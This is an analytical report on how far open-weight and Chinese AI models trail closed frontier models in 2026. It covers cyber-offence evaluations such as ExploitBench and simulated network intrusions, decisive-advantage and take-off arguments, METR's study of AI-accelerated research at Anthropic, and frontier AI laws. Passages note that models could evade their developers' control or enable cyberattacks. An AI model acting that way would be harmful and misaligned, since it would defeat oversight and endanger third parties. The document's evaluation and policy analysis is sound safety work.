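The trouble with DeepSeek's benchmarks is part of a wider pattern. Across 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026, open models lagged closed ones by about 4 to 6 months on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. The lag on each test is the time between the first closed model passing a given score, such as 50%, and the first open model passing it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several score thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By this measure, the lag was smallest around R1's release and has since grown on both public and private tests.

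The most likely reason for the difference is that developers tune their models to public tests. They may train on the questions by accident, or keep adjusting a model until its public scores rise. Closed developers can do this too, but a company that wants to show it has caught up has a strong incentive to focus on the most widely quoted tests.

Other factors could make private tests overstate the lag. All the abstract reasoning tests in the group are private, and open models may be weaker at that kind of problem. Testers often run open models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower a model's scores. Private questions can also reach the developers of closed models, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's service has to send the questions to that developer. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one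 of the private benchmarks. So the lag in general ability is probably longer than the public tests suggest, but perhaps not by the full 4 months.

### Lags in hacking ability

For rules aimed at the frontier, the lag in dangerous capabilities matters more than the lag in general ability. Hacking is the best-studied example. The AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, puts the recent lag at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

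Its first experiment used 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from 4 months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model from 5 months earlier. CAISI independently reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, comparing its hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

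The second experiment tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. In "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines, the attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost 7 months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not a leader in hacking even when new, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the top of AISI's range. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulations. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

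Open models may be no closer in ability even though their lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. If closed models now improve faster, they can make as much progress in 4–7 months as they previously made in 6–10. AISI adds that its result does not predict whether open models will soon reproduce the April 2026 advances of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed.

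A later estimate of the lag is no shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch's tests differ from AISI's, so the two estimates do not establish a trend, but they make it hard to argue that the lag in hacking was vanishing.

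A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Later that month Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. It was also the best evidence yet that China had caught up. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and first in Arena's votes on front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

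These results covered a much narrower range of skills than they seemed to. The newsletter article *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) pointed out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work. None tested hacking, biology or the use of very long documents, and they included little serious mathematics. When Epoch tested K3 on FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model 7 months older. Moonshot itself conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

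scaling01 estimated K3's backward-looking lag on two indexes, in two ways. One compares K3 with the leading American models just above and below its score. The other compares trend lines fitted to each country's leading models.

| Index | Lag from nearest models | Lag from trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

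So the choice of index changes the lag by more than 3 months. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index (the ECI) for general capability because agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. But K3's ECI score was preliminary, with a 90% interval from about 154 to 158. The low end is the level of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the high end is that of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, so the interval is consistent with a lag of 3 to 7 months.

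The forward-looking estimates of the lag were longer. If the trends held, Chinese models would reach the estimated level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Moonshot's own trend implied a wait of about 8.6 months. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view of the present lag, putting K3 at least 4 months behind and most likely 6. He noted that this was fewer months than before, but that more now happens in each month.

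A week after K3's launch, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The main benchmark, ExploitBench, consists of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into an attack, and it earns partial credit for intermediate stages. In the final stage, the attacker can run any code on the target. K3 reached this stage on 0 of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

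K3 did better in the simulated company network, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven.

K3 probably trailed closed models in hacking by 5 months at most, despite the score of 0 against 20. K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on the institutes' tests, and CAISI had matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model from February, so K3's closed equivalent was probably no older than that. Five months was long enough for such a large difference in scores because the closed models improved so much in April.

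The institutes called the test preliminary, and their overall hacking score for K3 rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure full ability, so a member of the public would have got less help from those models than the scores imply. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

K3's weakness at hacking also doesn't prove that it was equally far behind in everything else. Mowshowitz relays one possible explanation, that K3 was trained partly on the outputs of Claude Fable, which refuses hacking tasks. If so, K3 could have picked up Fable's general coding skill without its hacking skill.

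### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the newest figures

In June 2026, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag of open models would reach zero on 3 December. The title of the piece, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, was partly a joke. Dborin also repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks and found that their average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under 5 months. On 3 December, by Raschka's count, the best open model was 93 days behind.

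That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is K3 with more training after the initial phase. For a few days in October, it seemed to have nearly closed the gap. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical work at a computer's command line, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Artificial Analysis measured 67.2% for Moonshot's model, so the company wasn't exaggerating here. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis also gave it 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. No previous model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the top.

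Four days later Artificial Analysis switched to version 5 of the index. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46, and the gap widened from 3 points to 12. Tests with private questions or answers now made up 60% of the index. The wider gap fits the pattern of open models doing worse on private tests, but Artificial Analysis also changed the kinds of task at the same time, which may explain part of it.

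Raschka's 93 days come from a different scale, the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced alongside version 5 to track capability over time. The index gives a rough check on the forward-looking lag. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On this index, Kimi K3.1 Pro's closed equivalent dates from about 1 September, so Moonshot had passed Fable 5's level by 23 October at the latest. Anyone could download a model of that level by 4 November, less than 5 months after Fable 5's release. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, reached that level in December.

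A general index can mislead in either direction about a particular danger. In October, Maier (2026) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. A low hacking score for this model therefore wouldn't show that Moonshot couldn't build a model that was better at hacking. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such choices can lengthen the lag in public access even without any difference in skill.

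### Which claims of parity hold

The best Chinese models equal the American leaders at competition mathematics, and Moonshot's models have matched them at front-end design and command-line tasks. Cloutier and colleagues write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A lag on research mathematics may not matter to a customer who needs only those tasks.

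China has not caught up overall. After K3's launch, Axios announced that China had "just erased America's AI lead", but Mowshowitz rejects that claim because the evidence for it was a ranking on Arena. Broad measurements continued to show a lag, which tended to be longer on hard tests and on tests whose questions developers had not seen.

The fast-follower argument requires only that the lag be short and the weights public, not that the models be equally capable. Both conditions hold for general capability, though most of the broad estimates of the lag from 2026 are somewhat longer than the three to six months Sacks gave in January 2025.

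It is less certain whether the same holds for the most dangerous capabilities. Several careful studies have examined hacking, but UK AISI warns against applying its hacking results to anything else. Mowshowitz worries that open models get no standard testing for biological risks. K3 did better than he expected on GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgment in computational biology, beating Anthropic's Opus and GPT-5.5. That test measures research skill, not the ability to make a weapon, so it is only weak evidence of how long the lag in biology might be.

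## Whether one developer could still pull away

The leading developers' scores were close in November 2026, and the best open-weight models trailed the closed ones by months rather than years. The third step of the no-winner argument is a forecast that no developer will gain a decisive lead. Today's parity supports that forecast only if the causes of that parity persist, and some of those causes don't look durable. There is also decent evidence that progress at one leading developer has sped up, mostly because AI now helps with the research, and a lead of a few months is worth more when progress is fast.

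### What would count as a decisive lead

The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". He means advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The no-winner argument can use a slightly weaker definition, an advantage large enough to dominate all rivals.

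A lead is decisive only if rivals can't undo it, and ranking first falls far short of that. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index by 3 points in November, but this didn't stop OpenAI or Google from building a better model. Market leadership is a different kind of lead, but it can also be lost, because customers can switch suppliers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX that June, largely because it had focused early on business customers, but warned that the lead could be fleeting and doubted that the market would be winner-take-all.

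A rapid take-off would not necessarily put one developer ahead. Several developers could take off within weeks of each other and stay level. One developer could also gain a decisive lead without any take-off, say by buying most of the world's AI chips over ten years. Bostrom argues that whether one project pulls ahead depends on how long take-off lasts. If it lasts days, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, others have time to copy. If it lasts months or years, he thinks it could go either way. Even a long lead in a very powerful technology may not be decisive. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the American monopoly did not lead to world domination in that time.

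### What leapfrogging rules out

In the post that Marginal Revolution reprinted, Sacks took constant leapfrogging as a sign that no company had reached rapid take-off. That was a fair reading in August 2025, but leapfrogging in that year is weak evidence about later years, because people who expect a take-off also expect ordinary competition beforehand. A forecaster who expects a take-off in 2028 and one who never expects one would both have predicted it, so it gives no reason to prefer either forecast. It does count against predictions that a take-off would come by 2025, or that a model as good as GPT-5 would be enough to start one.

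His claim that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible" during a take-off is also a bit too strong. If two developers took off at nearly the same time, they could keep overtaking each other, and do so more quickly than before.

### The case for lasting parity, and the replies

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson gave the best-known argument for expecting parity, in a blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson thought a capable AI would consist mostly of many modest improvements found by different people in different places, with no single insight worth very much. To pull away, one team would have to outproduce the rest of the world combined. Secrecy would protect a team's lead but also slow the team down, because it would have to make everything for itself while the rest of the world could trade, specialize and copy.

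Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to improve its own design differs from earlier inventions because each improvement makes the next one easier to find. He cited humans, who can do far more than chimpanzees although their brains are not wildly different. He also doubted that projects with different designs could share much with each other.

Events have supported Hanson's view on sharing. Most leading language models descend from the same basic design, and a developer can train its model on the outputs of another developer's model without knowing how that model works internally. Self-improvement is harder to judge because there was little to observe for most of the period since 2008, when AI contributed little to AI research.

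Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already enormously useful. Investors and rivals will notice and invest heavily, leaving few cheap, large improvements for one project to find alone. Parity is a natural consequence, since developers who can all see what is valuable will work on the same things. Christiano counts a take-off as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

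His "slow" take-off is still extremely fast by any normal standard, and the most serious reply relies on that speed. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that the importance of a lead depends on how much happens during it, not how long it lasts. If the world makes decades' worth of technical progress in a year, a leader who is six months ahead might face rivals with badly outdated technology, even without a sudden jump.

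The history of reasoning models is some evidence for Christiano's side. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures at about the time the first such models came out in 2024, though perhaps not on tasks whose answers are hard to check. OpenAI released the first one, and DeepSeek had matched it by January 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI likewise both made large jumps in hacking ability. So the field has been through at least one acceleration without any developer pulling far ahead of the rest. But people were still doing most of the research in those cases, and the faster progress did not obviously lead to further acceleration.

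### What keeps developers close

Published research is the oldest cause of convergence. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. DeepSeek published an account of how it trained R1. Leading American developers now reveal much less than they did in 2017, so others can learn less from what they publish.

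Ideas also spread when employees move between developers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. But hiring doesn't always let a developer catch up. Meta recruited researchers from its rivals in 2025 with very large pay offers and was still well behind them in November 2026.

The leading developers also use similar hardware. Most train on chips that Nvidia or Google designed, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of these. Because they rely on the same few suppliers, one developer can't easily get hardware a generation better than the rest.

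Falling computing requirements help followers in particular. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need 8 × log₂(10), or about 27 months, to match the leader's current model through better algorithms alone. The measured lags are much shorter, so either the best followers have much more than a tenth of the leader's computing power, algorithms now improve faster than in the years Ho studied, or the followers are getting help from somewhere else.

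One kind of help is distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, which saves the follower much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation from American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique, as Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since developers everywhere distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and the practice is not illegal in itself. The American complaint is about distilling someone else's model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict when the aim is to build a competitor.

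How much of the parity comes from distillation is disputed. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation works much better for catching up with an existing model than for surpassing it. It also requires access to that model, so outsiders cannot distill a model that its developer never lets them use.

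### What could separate them

Computing power is the most obvious way one developer could pull away. Anthropic's compute commitments had reached roughly $800 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its stock-market prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and he expected the company to need more. Few companies can match that. A lead can also grow, because a developer with better models earns more revenue and can spend it on chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated that OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of 10. If those rates held, Anthropic's revenue would roughly triple relative to OpenAI's every year.

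They probably won't last long. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Rivals also don't have to pay for chips out of AI revenue. Google, for example, plans to raise $80 billion for its own expansion, which Axios gave as a reason to doubt Anthropic's staying power. Money seems more likely to put the top three companies ahead of everyone else than to put one of them ahead of the other two.

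Chip controls could widen the gap between countries. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. But a developer short of chips can still keep up in part by reading papers, hiring people and distilling other developers' models.

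Secrecy could also help one developer pull away. A method that a developer never publishes, and uses only in models that it never releases, reaches rivals only through leaks or departing staff. Developers clearly think they have such secrets. When the evaluation group METR studied research at Anthropic in 2026, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it made the cuts to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This doesn't prove that the secrets are worth much, since OpenAI and Google may well have found the same things and kept them secret too.

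The last candidate, AI that automates AI research, is the one that could turn a small lead into a large one. A developer's best model speeds up work on its successor, which speeds up work on the next. A rival whose best model is six months older gets less help from it. Secrecy also matters more in this case, because the leader could use its strongest model for research without exposing it to distillation.

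### Gaps that shrink on one measure and grow on another

Whether a difference in computing power leads to a lasting difference in capability depends on how capability is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer, whose training spending grows exponentially, with a developer on a small fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms keep increasing the effective computation (the raw amount, adjusted for efficiency) behind both developers' models, but the frontier developer's grows faster.

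Let both start from C₀, and let effective computation grow by a factor of a each year for the follower and b for the leader, where b > a > 1. If P(C) is the performance that a model reaches with computation C, the gap after t years is

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

If the measure has an upper limit, such as a score out of 100, this gap always shrinks to zero eventually, because the leader nears the limit first and can gain little more while the follower keeps improving. If the measure has no upper limit, the result depends on how quickly performance rises with computation, C. Under fairly mild conditions, the threshold is log log C, a function that rises extremely slowly. If performance rises more slowly than that, the gap still shrinks to zero. If it rises faster, the gap persists and may grow forever.

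The gap between two developers can shrink on one measure of a skill while it grows on another. Suppose a model fails at each step of a task with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. A follower that gets 99% of steps right can manage tasks of about 69 steps, and a leader that gets 99.9% right can manage about 690, ten times as many. The gap between them is 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps and about 620 steps in task length. If both models cut their error rates tenfold, the gap on the test would shrink to 0.09 points, while the gap in task length would grow to about 6,200 steps.

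In chess, whether capabilities have converged depends on the opponent. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra computing power gives no advantage against humans. It may still decide a game between two chess engines.

This counts against the no-winner argument, because most of the tests on which models cluster have an upper limit, so scores would eventually converge even if the leader's advantage on long or open-ended work were growing. A decisive lead would also mean beating rivals, which resembles one engine playing another. The result does give some support to the fast-follower argument. Certain harms need only a fixed level of skill, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, and the result implies that developers on small budgets may eventually reach any such level. In these cases, the paper concludes,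 restricting a rival's computing power delays the capability but does not prevent it.

The theorem concerns the very long run. Even on measures with an upper limit, the gap first widens and then narrows, so a frontier developer could pull away for years before the follower starts to catch up. The model also assumes that everyone shares the same improvements in algorithms and chips. Proprietary methods could slow the follower considerably, as the paper acknowledges, although some catching up continues as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. Finally, the model gives the follower a fixed budget, which describes a university or a small company fairly well but not Google trying to catch up with Anthropic.

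### What a six-month lag is worth

To put Kokotajlo's point about lags into numbers, suppose that capability is a quantity that can sensibly be counted from zero, such as the amount of useful research a model does in a day, and that the follower repeats the leader's path exactly six months later.

If capability doubles every D months, a developer with a lead of L months is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. This ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time and the lag do. With a doubling time of six months and a lag of six months, the leader is twice as capable. If progress speeds up so that capability doubles every three months, the same lag makes the leader four times as capable.

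Self-improvement could instead make the growth rate rise. A simple formula for this is capability = 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the date when the formula goes to infinity. When the leader is s months from T, its capability is 1/s and that of a follower six months behind is 1/(s + 6), so the ratio is (s + 6)/s.

| Assumed growth | Leader's capability relative to a follower 6 months behind |
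|---|---|
| Doubling every 6 months | 2 |
| Doubling every 3 months | 4 |
| 1/(T − t), 24 months before T | 1.25 |
| 1/(T − t), 6 months before T | 2 |
| 1/(T − t), 1 month before T | 7 |

These curves are only illustrations. Nobody knows whether AI capability follows any of them, and growth of the third kind has to break down before T because nothing real becomes infinite. But they show that a leader with a small advantage can still pull away later, even if its rival stays six months behind throughout. Two years before T, the leader in the third case is only 25% ahead, a smaller lead than in either case of steady doubling.

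To hold the leader's advantage at 25% until one month before T, a follower would have to cut its lag from six months to about a week. It could hardly copy the leader that fast if it had to wait for a public release and then train a new model.

The result changes if followers accelerate along with the leader. If two developers each gain 1 point a month on a scale like Epoch's, on which only differences matter, a follower 6 points behind is six months behind. If only the leader doubles its pace, the gap after a year is 18 points, and the follower needs 18 months at its own pace to reach the level the leader has by then. If both double their pace, the gap stays at 6 points and the lag falls to three months. So one can infer little about a developer's lead from a report that it has sped up without also knowing how fast its rivals are improving.

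### METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's study is the most detailed outside look so far at whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including benchmark results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

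The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

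METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't check much of this, because of the redactions, and the tasks in question mostly have clear right answers. Still, METR's staff saw the hidden evidence and had not gone in expecting this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, remarks that the team had not anticipated substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive a take-off.)

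Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the pace of progress would imply a much larger speed-up in the research itself. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Better models come from more training computation and better methods, and only the improvement in methods has sped up. For overall progress to double, methods therefore have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of each, so to achieve the whole gain alone, the work has to speed up by a factor of 2² to 3², or 4 to 9. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12.

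Cotra warns that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same reasoning implies two limits on the leader's advantage. Research that depends on experiments can't go faster than the supply of chips allows, and a rival with more chips could make up for a weaker model. And if each discovery is harder than the one before, the leader has to put in the full effort for every new idea, while followers get some of them secondhand. Cotra's calculations don't show whether these limits would keep rivals close.

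METR compared Anthropic's recent models only with its earlier ones and did not make the same comparison for OpenAI or Google. When it included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than the rest, but METR offers two other explanations. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

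The public rankings give a rough check. If Anthropic had doubled its pace in October 2025 and its closest rivals had not, one would expect a wide gap a year later, but in November 2026 OpenAI and Google were only 3 and 4 points behind on the Intelligence Index. Perhaps they accelerated too, which would fit Mowshowitz's remark that OpenAI has been describing the same trend. But the check is weak because, as he also notes, one could argue from released models alone that nothing had changed except for a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR added the unreleased models, and nobody has published comparable data from Anthropic's rivals.

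### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. AI, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

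The company said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. It did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. The day before, it had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That assessment is compatible with the decision, which was about where the company's research is heading rather than about that model.

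METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the line. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied an acceleration of 1.97, just short of 2, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the July models had not crossed the line.

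Like METR's estimate, the threshold measures Anthropic against its own earlier pace, so a company could meet it while falling behind its rivals. In an addition to its filing on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Public scores appear even later than a company's internal data, so if one developer did begin to pull away, the rankings would probably be among the last places to show it.

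Anthropic writes as though it could lose its lead. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Companies list everything that might go wrong in a prospectus, so the warning is only modest evidence about the state of the competition. It does suggest that Anthropic expects its rivals to be trying the same thing.

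## Why rules single out a few developers

The fourth premise of the no-winner argument is that frontier-targeted rules rest on the fear that one developer will gain a decisive lead. The laws and bills themselves give this premise little support. They address the harm a model could cause people, and they apply the same way whether one company meets their thresholds or ten do. The problems that parity causes for these rules are mostly about where to set the thresholds.

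### Who the rules cover

The table compares five laws and bills with a proposal from Anthropic, a company that most of them would cover. The details of the state laws come largely from *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The details of the draft Great American AI Act come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The other American entries come from the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June.

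| Rule | Status | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety plan and risk assessments; report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and file ownership details with the state |
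| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or of others that the European Commission designates | Evaluate models; assess and reduce risks; secure the model; report incidents |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $50 million, with more duties for large ones | Similar to SB 53, plus outside audits of large developers every six months |
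| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Depends on the tier |
| Anthropic's proposal | Published June 2026 | Developers of models above 10^25 operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Test for four kinds of danger; publish a risk report every six months; hire outside evaluators |

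The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, goes furthest in matching duties to size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million over the past three years and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, would also need a safety plan and a yearly independent audit of whether it follows the plan. For a "very large" developer, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending threshold is $10 billion. A government-licensed organization would examine such a developer at least every six months and judge whether its plan is good enough, which is much harder than judging whether the company follows it.

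The European law covers more developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarize its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Only providers in the systemic-risk tier have to assess and reduce risks. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had still not requested technical standards for general-purpose models by October 2025 and instead points companies to a voluntary code of practice.

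A model becomes a legal concern if it could cause certain listed harms. The FRONTIER Act bill uses the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. The model must materially contribute to the harm by helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The European code of practice adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A model from the fifth-ranked developer meets any of these definitions if it can cause the harm described.

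Anthropic's proposal comes closest to reflecting the fear of a runaway leader. One of the four dangers it lists is automated research and development, the process that would drive a take-off. But Anthropic lists it because automation could speed up or worsen the other three dangers, which are biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The proposal does not mention that one company might outrun the rest.

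A defender of the no-winner argument could reply that the fear of losing control of AI amounts to a fear of take-off. The reply is somewhat persuasive for the largest versions of that danger, in which an AI system overpowers everyone. If parity makes a take-off less likely, someone who worries only about those versions has reason to worry a little less. But the reply doesn't apply to weapons, ordinary cyberattacks, or smaller losses of control.

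### Why only a few companies

The first reason usually given for regulating only a few developers is that dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in the most capable models, before anyone knows how to handle them. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, this led an administration that opposed AI regulation to consider a government review of such models before release. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a jump in hacking ability the same month. With the leading developers this close in capability, officials had two such models to consider, and the concern grew.

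The companies are also few and easy to find, and they can afford to comply. Training at the frontier costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten such firms in the United States. A safety plan costs such a company almost nothing by comparison, while the same paperwork could take up much of a ten-person start-up's time. Regulators are also short of staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

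Another reason is that much of the harm would fall on outsiders. If someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients didn't choose that model and can't punish its developer by switching to another. The developer may face lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but no company could pay for all the damage from a pandemic. The developer therefore has less reason to prevent the harm than if it bore the whole cost. Economists call such a cost an externality, and it exists in competitive markets as well as in monopolies.

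Governments also know much less than developers do. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to dangers such as bioterrorism. METR could measure Anthropic's acceleration only because Anthropic gave METR's staff access. Ball and Ramakrishnan think reducing this uncertainty is arguably the main job of frontier regulation for now, and it is what SB 53 does best.

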